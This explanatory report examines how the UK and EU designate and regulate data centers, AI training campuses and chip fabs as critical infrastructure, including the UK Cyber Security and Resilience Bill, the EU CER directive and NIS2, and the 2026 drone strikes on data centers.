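# Critical infrastructure designation and protective security rules for chip fabs and data centers

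## What critical infrastructure status is, and which sites are at issue

Critical infrastructure means facilities, systems and services, such as power grids, waterworks and payment systems, whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or public safety. Governments officially designate infrastructure as critical, and the legal effect of designation varies by country. Some governments can inspect designated infrastructure and issue binding orders to its owners, while others do little more than invite owners to share information.

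Officials also use the word "designation" loosely. It can mean a minister's announcement about an industry, a legal notice that puts duties on a named firm, membership of a protected sector, a license or register entry for one facility, or a rule that puts a place under armed or legal protection. This matters for data centers, the buildings full of servers that run online services, and for fabs, the factories that make semiconductor chips. The UK announced in 2024 that data centers had critical infrastructure status. In the US, members of Congress were still asking in April 2026 whether data centers should have their own sector, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

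### Three official definitions

The most commonly cited American definition of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), comes from a statute that Congress passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would have a debilitating effect on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

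European Union law defines critical infrastructure by the service it supports. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), usually called the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is any asset, facility, network or system necessary for providing such a service. National governments identify the organizations that provide these services as "critical entities", so the status attaches to an organization rather than a building.

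The UK term is critical national infrastructure (CNI). *Critical National Infrastructure*, from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, gives the official definition. It covers assets and essential workers whose "loss or compromise" could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Not everything in a listed sector qualifies. According to NPSA, the government department that leads on the sector decides what does, so a statement that "data centers are CNI" does not mean that every server room is critical.

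Protective security is separate from CNI status and covers physical, personnel and cyber measures against deliberate harm. NPSA advises on the physical and personnel parts. According to MI5's *Protective security*, its remit has extended well beyond CNI since 2023, to businesses and academia. A British firm can therefore get the state's security advice without having CNI status.

### Importance, duty and protection

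Whether a site is important, whether its owner has any obligations, and whether the state protects it are largely separate questions, though public debate tends to conflate them.

A site's importance depends on the consequences of losing it, which can be large even if the site is small. In January 2019, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan, on the coldest day of the year, led the governor to urge residents to turn down their thermostats and carmakers to stop production. Officials find such importance hard to judge in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress then demanded a stricter, classified list, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. In 2022, officials at CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure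 Security Agency, and others told congressional auditors that the list was of little use.

Being on such a list does not create a general duty either. American policy leaves owners responsible for their own risks and relies mostly on voluntary cooperation, with binding rules for particular industries, such as pipelines after a 2021 ransomware attack. In the EU, a government that identifies a data center operator as a critical entity must also tell the operator that the directive's main duties do not apply to it, because the EU's cyber security law already imposes comparable ones. National law can provide otherwise.

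Amazon's data centers have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) pointed out, these are meant to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. The owner pays for them. In an ordinary emergency, the state contributes the nearest police force. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article in the police trade outlet Police1, notes that a data center's customers may be thousands of miles away, while the officer who responds is local and may know nothing about the building.

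### From terrorism to all hazards

Critical infrastructure policy took its modern form in the US in the 1990s, as officials grew worried about the economy's dependence on computers. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), President Clinton defined critical infrastructures as the physical and computer systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". He acknowledged the dangers of equipment failure, human error and weather, but the directive's five-year goal concerned intentional acts. He preferred market incentives to regulation. After September 11, critical infrastructure protection became largely a branch of counterterrorism, and the federal budget request for it rose from $2.6 billion for fiscal 2002 to $12.2 billion for fiscal 2004. After Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the New Orleans levees in 2005, advisers argued that guarding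 assets against terrorists was a "brittle" policy. In 2013, President Obama made resilience against "all hazards" the stated aim, including accidents and weather as well as attacks.

The European Union moved in the same direction, but more slowly. *Council Directive 2008/114/EC* (2008) followed a 2005 decision to consider all hazards but give terrorism priority. It covered only energy and transport, and only infrastructure whose loss would significantly affect at least two member states. Lawmakers named information technology as the next sector to add. A 2019 evaluation found that protecting individual assets could not prevent every disruption in such an interconnected economy. A 2022 directive replaced the 2008 directive and covers eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure, and hazards "natural or man-made, accidental or intentional". The United States may now be moving away from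 the all-hazards approach. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a shift to a "risk-informed" one, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the difference was not explained in detail.

Under the older approach, officials pick out vital assets and harden them. The resilience approach is to keep a function going when parts fail, which makes any single asset less critical. Cloud companies built their business on resilience long before governments took an interest in them.

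### The attacks of 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are clusters of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut should disable only one. In early March 2026, after US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it came down nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military.

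The disruption was severe in the Gulf, though AP's description of it as localized and limited was fair for the rest of the world. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes took out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region at once, which standard recovery plans did not cover. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payments suffered outages. In April, a disruption to a second Bahrain zone made that whole region unavailable. In September, Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that AWS could not restore the Bahrain region, or data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. By then, most customers had resumed operations elsewhere using backups or copies they could still reach. The UAE was considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for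 a major AI data center project.

Data centers became targets in the Russia-Ukraine war that autumn. From September 23, Russian forces hit sites in Kyiv belonging to at least eight companies, according to *Украйна започна атаки срещу центрове за данни в Русия* in the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa. On October 8, Ukrainian drones struck Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region, and started a fire at a data center of Yandex, the country's leading internet company. Yandex suspended the site. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* reported that the site housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training its language model, YandexGPT.

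At first it was unclear whether the drones were meant for the data center. It stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that serves the Russian defence industry and has been under UK sanctions since 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Later strikes on Yandex sites in Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11, and then on data centers of the bank Sber and the social network VK, make an accident hard to believe. Yandex restored access to its key services only toward the end of October, according to *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti.

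Moscow's first formal response was a decree, signed by President Putin on November 2, that requires every commercial data center operator to reserve 10% of its capacity for a state-approved list of online services meant to stay up during attacks and internet shutdowns. The requirement is the same however important an operator's own sites are, and it does not physically protect them. The digital and defence ministries held separate talks on protection.

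### Four test sites

Facilities that look alike can differ greatly in who is harmed when they stop operating and how soon. Four kinds of site are useful for testing any set of rules.

**A colocation data center serving hospitals and banks** rents space, power and cooling to many customers, who run their own systems there. If the building goes offline, hospital staff can lose access to patient records and card payments can stop working for bank customers within minutes, unless the tenant has paid for a second site. The landlord cannot make that choice for the tenants, and may not know which of their systems matter most. The Kyiv strikes are the closest recent case, though the tenants known to be affected were of other kinds. More than 100,000 households lost internet service, online shops and file-sharing services went down, and television broadcasts stopped.

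In **a cloud region that runs AI models for customers**, the provider owns the machines, and thousands of firms may depend on them, some in other countries. If the region fails, software that sends requests to those models immediately stops getting answers. The region matters more than any single building. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing one Amazon data center would be relatively unimportant, but that losing several could leave too little capacity for the work. There may be little spare capacity for AI. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), the head of a company that partners with AWS stressed that computing capacity for running AI models is already scarce. Customers with copies of their data and somewhere to run their software recover in hours or days, while the rest wait for repairs.

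**An AI training campus used by one developer** is a very large data center site that exists mainly to train models. If it shuts down, the training run stops and the developer loses time and money. The public notices nothing that day, because the models already on sale usually run elsewhere. The harm to others emerges over months, through a delayed product or, for a government that relies on the developer, lost ground against a rival state.

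At Sasovo, training machines and a whole zone of Yandex's cloud went down together, which allows a rough comparison of the two. The failures that outsiders reported were in ordinary online services. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* lists Russian news sites, the national railway, and property and classified-ad platforms. Yandex later said that none of its supercomputers had been damaged and that it was moving them to new sites, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). The comparison is limited because the highest-ranked of the three supercomputers was 101st in the world in June 2026, and nobody could move a modern campus in a few weeks. A developer may also serve customers from its training site, in which case an outage there hurts people as quickly as one in a cloud region.

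A **leading-edge fab** is a factory that makes the most advanced chips. Closing one doesn't take websites offline. Chips spend months in production, and finished ones sit in warehouses and packaging plants, so chip designers, server makers and cloud companies run short only after weeks or months. The shortage then lasts because few other factories can make the same chips, and a replacement takes years to build and equip. This timing is inferred from how fabs work, because the strikes on data centers provide no evidence about it.

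### Service, equipment and secrets

An attacker can do damage at a site without shutting it down. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client note from the US law firm WilmerHale, lists three reasons for foreign adversaries to take an interest in data centers: they hold concentrated sensitive data, they house export-controlled chips, and their failure can cause widespread disruption.

Loss of service, destruction of equipment and theft of secrets can each happen without the others. When a drone hit VK's data center on the night of October 18, the company reported that its services stayed available as normal. Yandex's service came back after strikes, but some customer data was lost. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* put the permanent loss at 2.84% of affected customer data, all of it without backups, and reported that customers who had switched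 on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) or a fab's production recipes while every machine keeps running. The thief then has most of what a rival would want, and the owner may never notice.

The official definitions cover these harms unevenly. The European Union's 2022 directive defines an "incident" as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could do so. Copying a file does not disrupt a service, so a theft counts only if the thief's access also threatens the service. The American definition is based on incapacity or destruction, and stealing a design causes neither. British officials have more room to count theft, because their test includes "compromise" and effects on national security.

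Each remedy also addresses only certain harms. Backups in another region keep a service running, but every extra copy of a secret must also be guarded. Blast walls don't protect against insiders, people who use their authorized access to steal, sabotage or help others do so, and staff vetting doesn't protect against drones. For a training campus or a fab, theft may well do more harm than an outage, yet the American and European definitions cover theft least.

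## Designation by announcement: UK data centers since 2024

The UK's definition of critical national infrastructure is wide enough to cover the theft of secrets, but it has no effect until someone applies it and attaches consequences. On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure. They were the first addition to the list since the space and defence sectors in 2015. More than two years later, Parliament had still not finished the law that would give data center operators duties to go with the status.

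### What ministers promised in 2024

The UK government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, described what amounts to a support service. A team of senior officials would watch for threats to the sector, give it priority access to security agencies including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordinate the emergency services during an incident. If criminals attacked a data center holding hospital records, the government would intervene to ensure that contingency plans protected appointments and operations.

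The designation did not require operators to do anything. The announcement set no size limit and did not list qualifying buildings, though according to a note at the end, the status covered cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as the physical sites. The lead department decides which assets in a sector count as critical national infrastructure, so owners could not tell from the announcement whether their buildings qualified. Ministers did not promise police guards or staff vetting, which come under other laws.

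Ministers also claimed that people's data was now less likely to be compromised and that the new status would deter cyber criminals. Early warnings may well prevent some attacks, and coordinated help may shorten some outages. The deterrence claim is less plausible, because ransom gangs look for victims that cannot tolerate being offline, and CNI status publicly identifies data centers as such victims.

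The announcement makes more sense as a message to investors. It came out the same day the government welcomed plans for a £3.75 billion data center in Hertfordshire, an investment Kyle called a vote of confidence. The UK head of Equinix, a large colocation company, and the trade body techUK both praised the decision. The industry had little reason to object, since the status brings it help without adding any burden.

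The UK government acknowledged in *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, that there were still "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience". It was worried partly because ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity. Cloud companies were a partial exception because regulations from 2018 already applied to cloud computing services, but those regulations placed no duties on colocation companies.

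### A bill that is not yet law

Ministers announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in summer 2024, shortly before data centers became CNI. The bill would amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which cover essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told MPs that the regulations were the UK's only cross-sector cyber security rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The bill would extend the regulations to data centers, firms that manage other companies' IT, and companies that control large electrical loads.

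The government introduced the bill on November 12, 2025. MPs examined it in committee in February 2026 and passed it on June 16, and the House of Lords began its own committee stage on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It later returned to the Commons, where MPs debated a clause on AI agents that the Lords had added. At the end of November 2026, the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

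The duties won't start at Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an act. Ministers must first bring the data center provisions into force through secondary legislation, the detailed rules they make under an act. The bill's requirements for operators described below are therefore not yet in force, and some may change.

### From megawatts to racks

Under the bill, providing a data center becomes an essential service in its own right. The service consists of a physical structure with a hall for housing, connecting and running IT equipment, plus the power, cooling, security and resilience systems that support it. Any operator above a size threshold automatically becomes an "operator of essential services", the legal category to which the duties apply.

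Size here means rated IT load, the electrical power supplied to a data center's computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold is generally 1 megawatt (MW), but it is 10 MW for an enterprise data center, which serves only its owner's computing needs. The same rules apply to foreign companies that provide the service in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing for operators.

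Fewer than ten AI racks, or cabinets of servers, can take a data center over the general threshold of 1 MW. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips, draws roughly 120 kilowatts. At that figure, eight racks draw 960 kilowatts and stay below the threshold, and a ninth takes the site over it. An enterprise data center reaches 10 MW with 84 racks, or 6,048 chips. If a newer rack draws 200 kilowatts, five racks reach 1 MW and 50 reach 10 MW. A rack of ordinary servers might draw 8 kilowatts, so it would take 125 racks to reach 1 MW and 1,250 to reach 10 MW. A colocation company with a single row of AI racks could therefore have a regulator while a neighbor with a hundred ordinary racks does not.

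Large AI sites would far exceed both thresholds. The government has named five AI Growth Zones, which are meant to support data centers of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). A 500 MW site would be about 50 times the enterprise threshold and a quarter of the UK's present capacity of roughly 2,000 MW. Ministers would be able to adjust the scope of the rules as technology and risks change.

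### Does the bill cover a training campus?

A campus where one developer trains its own models in buildings it owns fits the definition of an enterprise data center, and any site large enough to be called a campus exceeds the 10 MW threshold for that category. If the developer rents the buildings instead, they no longer serve only their owner's needs, so the 1 MW threshold applies and the duties fall on the landlord that operates them.

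"Essential service" is an odd label for a data center used to train AI models, because the public might not notice its failure for months. The government could have left such sites out, but AI was part of the case for regulating data centers. According to Parallel Parliament, MPs heard in committee that training AI models depends on abundant computing capacity in secure data centers.

As it stands, the bill looks much better suited to keeping a data center running than to protecting the confidential data inside. It would require an operator to manage risks to the network and information systems on which its essential service relies. For a data center, that service is the building with its power and cooling, so the relevant systems are things like the controls for chillers, generators and door locks. A thief who used a developer's own software to copy model weights from the servers inside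 might never touch a system that the duty covers. This is an inference from the government's summary of the definitions, and a court or a later code of practice might take a wider view, especially where one company owns both the building and the servers.

The incident reporting rules are broader and cover any incident with a significant impact in the UK, which could include the theft of a leading AI model.

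The duties would not apply to data center services that the intelligence agencies provide, or to services that handle secret or top secret data for the government. If a developer trained models on secret government data, part of its campus might be exempt, although the rules for handling classified material would then apply.

### What operators would have to do

The regulator would be Ofcom, which already oversees broadcasting and telecoms. Within three months of coming under the regime, an operator would have to send Ofcom its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives, and then report significant changes.

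An operator's main duty under the bill would be to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks, prevent incidents and limit the damage from those that happen, so that the service continues. An operator cannot yet tell from the bill whether it needs, for example, a second power feed or a stronger fence. Ministers intend to fill in the detail through secondary legislation and a statutory code of practice, which will guide Ofcom when it assesses compliance. The government mentions physical resilience among the subjects that secondary legislation may cover.

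Under the 2018 regulations, an operator of an essential service must report an incident only if it has significantly affected the continuity of the service, and has up to 72 hours to do so. Under the bill, a data center operator would have to send a first notice to Ofcom and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and a full report within 72 hours. It would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. According to Mondaq, these would include an intruder planting malicious software for later use, even if the operator removes it before it is used.

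The bill would also require reports of physical failures, because for data centers it covers significant interruptions that leave the network systems themselves unaffected. In July 2022, two data centers serving one National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals and costing the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. A failure like this would be reportable, as would a drone strike that cut the power.

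Operators would also have to tell affected customers "as soon as reasonably practicable". For hospitals and banks in a colocation data center, this could matter more than any report to Ofcom, since a tenant with a backup site can only switch to it in time if the operator tells it about the problem.

To check compliance, Ofcom could demand information, inspect sites, enter premises and interview staff. It could also order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while a breach continues. Regulators could designate companies as "critical suppliers", which might bring firms that maintain cooling equipment or provide security services under direct regulation.

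Under a separate and stronger power, the secretary of state would be able to direct a regulated company to take particular steps against a national security risk, and the direction would take precedence over other legal or regulatory requirements. The 2024 announcement gave ministers no comparable power, and a data center operator could ignore any advice they offered.

### How large the fines could be

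The bill caps penalties for less serious failures at £10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For more serious failures, such as a breach of the security or notification duties, the cap is £17 million or 4%, again whichever is greater. The table applies these limits to three invented companies: a small colocation firm, a large one, and a technology group about as large as the world's biggest.

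| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum for a less serious failure | Maximum for a more serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £10 million | £17 million |
| £600 million | £12 million | £24 million |
| £500 billion | £10 billion | £20 billion |

The fixed amounts weigh most heavily on small firms. The colocation company with £50 million in turnover could in theory lose about a third of a year's revenue, while the technology group could lose 4%. In the upper tier, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds £425 million. It applies to worldwide turnover, even for a foreign AI developer with one modest UK site. Ofcom can impose much smaller fines, so the practical threat will depend on how it uses its powers.

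### Objections from industry and from peers

Microsoft objects that the bill could regulate cloud companies twice for the same data centers. A company that builds data centers solely to run its own cloud service already has duties under the 2018 regulations. The bill could add duties as a data center operator, so a single outage might require reports under both sets of duties. Microsoft has asked for the bill to exclude data centers that only serve as infrastructure for another regulated digital service. An AI developer that sells access to its models from its own campus may face the same problem if the law treats that as a cloud service.

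The duties do overlap, but the exclusion would remove some of the country's largest sites from the only part of the regime written for buildings, including its rules on physical failures. A single report that satisfied both sets of duties would remove much of the burden while keeping those rules in place. The government's factsheet does not include the exclusion, and its only exemptions concern national security. On burdens in general, the government says that the measures must be proportionate and that it will work out the technical detail with Ofcom and the industry.

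Operators may still find it hard to budget for the new rules. Regulators may recover the full cost of their supervision from the firms they supervise, so operators will pay for Ofcom's inspectors as well as their own improvements. Secondary legislation may settle reporting thresholds, security requirements and the definition of a critical supplier. Mondaq's business briefing *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes these details as no less important than the act itself. In August 2026 the government also floated new measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. Such a ban might affect where data center operators buy network switches or power equipment.

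Some peers wanted to use the bill to control AI itself. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government objected that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". On October 19 it put forward its own, milder amendment, meant to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

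The resulting clause lets the government gather information when an incident stems from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, Jack Miller, whose company monitors such agents, complains that most near misses would go unreported. He also recounts that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. The complaint about near misses is fair for most businesses but weaker for data centers, because their reporting duty explicitly includes near misses.

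### Planning permission and grid connections

CNI status did not change who would decide the planning application for the Hertfordshire project, or on what grounds. The company behind the project, DC01UK, had just submitted its plans to Hertsmere Borough Council when Kyle made the announcement, and ministers presented the new status as reassurance for businesses like DC01UK.

The help developers now receive comes from planning policy. In England, councils must give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centers, both when they write local policies and when they decide applications. This applies whether or not the proposed building would count as CNI, though a developer may cite CNI status as further evidence of need. A council may still refuse permission if it finds that the harm, for instance to protected countryside, outweighs the need.

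A developer can also avoid the council by opting into the regime for "nationally significant infrastructure projects", in which the secretary of state decides. Although the name resembles "critical national infrastructure" (CNI), the regime is a route to planning permission, and using it does not give a project CNI status or any security duty.

Electricity is often the bigger obstacle, because a developer can wait years for a grid connection. In October 2026, as local opposition to data centers grew, the government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Developers that sign up agree to meet what the government calls "strict tests", including high environmental standards and investment in skills. In return, data centers that the government considers "strategic" get help connecting to the grid faster. "Exceptionally strategic" ones may run on their own generators, such as gas turbines,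 while they wait.

"Strategic" is another official label for a data center, but it works differently from CNI status. As Clark and colleagues describe the scheme, a site gets the benefits only if it meets the tests, and a developer that fails them loses something of great commercial value. A company planning a 500 MW campus may care much more about those benefits than about priority access to the NCSC. The covenant could therefore influence how companies build new campuses before the bill affects how they run them.

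### A ban on paying ransoms

On December 3, 2026, the government announced a plan to ban public bodies and critical national infrastructure (CNI) providers from paying ransomware demands and to require medium and large private businesses to report attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Ministers intend to put the measures into a National Security Bill. They gave no timetable and did not explain how they would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Organizations that broke the ban could face fines, and it would also cover extortion in which criminals steal data without encrypting anything, according to a BBC report cited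 in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026).

The Cabinet Office gave power stations and transport hubs as examples of CNI providers. Whether the ransomware payment ban would also cover data centers depends on the word "regulated", because the ban would apply to "regulated" owners and operators, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban for Public-Sector Bodies, Critical National Infrastructure* (2026). If that is the final wording, a colocation company might come under the ban only after the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes effect, because until then it has no cyber security regulator. A cloud company could come under it sooner because the 2018 regulations already cover it. If the ban instead applied to everything the government calls CNI, the 2024 announcement would gain legal force. Its lack of a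 size limit or a list of sites would then become a serious problem, because a company needs to know whether a ransom payment is illegal before making it.

Colocation also complicates the ban, because criminals often attack a tenant's systems and not the landlord's. The landlord could not pay a ransom, but a private tenant outside the ban could, so criminals would still have a reason to attack tenants.

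The argument for the ban is that criminals will stop attacking organizations that cannot pay. By removing the profit, the ban gives the government a much better way to deter attacks, in theory, than it had in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to a 2025 consultation supported a targeted ban, but practitioners have been more doubtful. At a workshop held by the defence think tank RUSI in early 2025, some of the 38 participants thought a ban would do little to reduce attacks, because most gangs choose victims opportunistically and UK organizations probably make up less than a tenth of victims worldwide. Many participants came from sectors that the ban would restrict, but the point about opportunism is strong, because a gang that scans the internet for weak systems may not know or care that a victim is British infrastructure until after the attack.

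James Neilson, a sales executive at the security company OPSWAT, warned that gangs would turn to organizations outside the ban, and that victims who obeyed it could face long and expensive disruption. Such disruption would be especially harmful at data centers because their customers would suffer too. An operator with good backups can recover without paying, so the ban makes the resilience measures in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill more urgent.

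Backups don't help when a thief threatens to publish stolen data. If an AI developer ran its own regulated campus in the UK and a thief stole its model weights, the developer could be barred from paying to keep them private. The ban would at least keep it from relying on a criminal's promise to delete the copy.

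## Designation of a firm by law: the EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive

The European Union set out duties before naming the organizations they would apply to, whereas the UK announced a status first and left the duties for later. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) sets out what an organization must do once a national government has identified it as critical. Governments had until July 17, 2026 to identify these organizations. Power companies, hospitals and data center operators can all be among them, but the data center operators' duties come from NIS2, a cybersecurity law the EU adopted on the same day as CER. NIS2 covers fences and backup generators as well as software.

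### How a government identifies a critical entity

The European Union's directive first required each government to produce a national resilience strategy and risk assessment by January 17, 2026. Governments must renew both at least every four years. The assessment covers accidents, natural disasters, health emergencies and hostile acts, including terrorism. It must also consider how far each sector relies on the others and on suppliers abroad, so a proper assessment should show whether a country's hospitals depend on a few data centers.

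Governments identify critical entities using the European Commission's list of essential services in the directive's eleven sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU Commission publishes list identifying critical entities for key sectors*. They can add services of their own. Chipmaking is in none of the eleven sectors, though NIS2 covers it in a more lightly regulated category.

A government must then identify every organization that meets all the criteria in Article 6: it provides at least one essential service, it operates and has its critical infrastructure in the country, and an incident would cause "significant disruptive effects" on its own service or on other essential services that depend on it.

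Governments exercise most of their judgment in deciding what counts as "significant". Under Article 7, they weigh the number of users, how much other sectors depend on the service, the severity and length of the damage, the organization's market share, the area affected, and whether customers have an alternative. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these factors. Governments may set their own, but must report them to the Commission.

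A colocation data center with only thirty tenants could qualify if some of them are hospitals and banks, because other sectors would then depend on it. If those tenants have paid for backup sites elsewhere, those alternatives count against identification, so officials would have to find out what the tenants have bought. A cloud region is an easier case because it has many users, a large market share and customers in several countries.

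An AI training campus that a developer owns and uses alone probably fails the first criterion. The digital infrastructure sector covers companies that provide data center services to others, and the preamble to NIS2, the directive that supplies the definition, excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes. The British bill would cover the same campus once it passed 10 megawatts. If the developer rents the campus, the landlord provides a service, but officials would still struggle to identify an essential service that would be interrupted if a training run stopped.

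A government must notify each organization within a month of identifying it. The directive does not require governments to publish the names, and the Commission receives only the number of critical entities for each sector and service. That is sensible because a public list would help attackers, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how a government has applied the tests.

### What a critical entity must do

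A critical entity must first assess its own risks within nine months of the notification, and repeat the assessment at least every four years. The assessment must cover both the services the entity depends on and those who depend on the entity. A power company, for example, must consider the telecoms networks it needs to run the grid and the data centers and hospitals that lose power when the grid fails.

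The remaining duties begin ten months after the notification. If a government identified a company on the last permitted day and notified it a month later, the company would have until May 17, 2027 to assess its risks and would face the other duties from June 17, 2027. So in December 2026, the directive's full duties can apply only to companies that were notified by early February 2026.

Article 13 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prevent incidents, limit the damage and restore the service. Physical protection can include fencing, barriers, perimeter monitoring, detection equipment and access controls. Recovery planning includes finding alternative suppliers. The company must also manage the security risks that staff and contractors pose, partly by deciding who needs a background check. It must describe these measures in a resilience plan and appoint a liaison officer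 to deal with the authorities. The article does not specify details such as fence height or how many days a generator must run, but the Commission has a mandate to add technical specifications.

The company must notify the authority within 24 hours of learning of an incident that significantly disrupts the service or could do so and, where relevant, send a detailed report within a month. Notifying the authority does not increase the company's legal liability. The authority must reply with any information that could help the company respond, so companies have a reason to report besides avoiding a fine.

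Inspectors can visit the site, order audits and set a deadline for fixing failures. Companies keep the right to a hearing, to an independent court and to protection of their trade secrets. Member states set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The directive gives no amounts, and the German example below shows how low a government can set them.

In return, the state must support critical entities. Under Article 10, this support may include guidance, exercises, advice and training, and governments may pay for improvements where the public interest justifies it and EU state aid rules permit it. Governments must also share the relevant parts of their national risk assessments. Article 10 does not oblige a government to post guards at a site or defend it from attack.

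Companies that provide the same essential service in at least six member states can also receive an advisory mission, in which experts from the Commission and the countries concerned review their protection. The home government must request or agree to the mission, and afterwards must ensure that the company takes the Commission's opinion into account.

### Why the duties stop at data centers

Article 8 exempts banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure from the directive's duties, inspections, penalties and advisory missions. According to the preamble, digital infrastructure is exempt because NIS2 already requires companies to protect the "physical components and environment" of their systems. Lawmakers judged NIS2's requirements at least equivalent to the directive's, so a second set of duties would only have added paperwork.

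Governments must still identify data center operators as critical if they meet the tests, because the other sectors depend on them. The state must also still support critical entities despite the exemption. For a data center operator, identification under CER therefore resembles the UK announcement of 2024 in that it brings an offer of help but no obligations of its own.

Identification has legal effects outside the directive. The government must pass the operator's name to the NIS2 authority within a month, and a critical entity automatically belongs to the stricter of NIS2's two classes, whatever its size. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran warned in *Critical entity identification deadline looms large* (2026) that identification could affect corporate transactions. According to a Mondaq briefing, Germany's new rules also affect the screening of foreign investment.

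The exemption also denies data center operators the directive's route to background checks on staff in sensitive roles. It makes them ineligible for the directive's advisory missions, although a cloud region with customers in a dozen countries would be an obvious candidate.

### What NIS2 requires of a data center

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large data center companies, roughly those with 50 or more employees, without an official having to select them. Large ones are "essential entities", which authorities can inspect at any time. The rest are "important entities", which authorities normally examine only after signs of a problem. National law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. If a government identifies a small colocation company as critical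 under CER, the company can thus receive a notice that it has no duties under that directive, but the same decision can also bring closer inspection and a higher maximum fine under NIS2.

NIS2 mainly requires organizations to manage risks to their network and information systems. Their measures must follow an "all-hazards approach" that protects the systems and their physical environment, and the preamble mentions theft, fire, flood, power failures and unauthorized physical access. A Commission regulation of October 2024 gives more detailed rules for data center, cloud and similar companies. They must protect their facilities from power failures and consider redundant supplies and contracts for emergency fuel. They must also set security perimeters, control entry and monitor their premises for intruders, but they can choose whether to use guards, cameras or both for the monitoring.

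The lawmakers' claim of equivalence is reasonably accurate for a data center. NIS2 protects a building for the sake of the computers inside it, and almost everything in a data center is there for the computers. A power company also needs a law that protects its turbines and high-voltage cables in their own right, because they are not the environment of an information system.

One weakness is that cyber security authorities supervise NIS2, and their inspectors may know less about perimeter fences or explosions than about software. Another is that the duty covers only the operator's own systems and premises. It can require a data center to prepare for losing its grid connection, but does not require anyone to protect the nearby substation.

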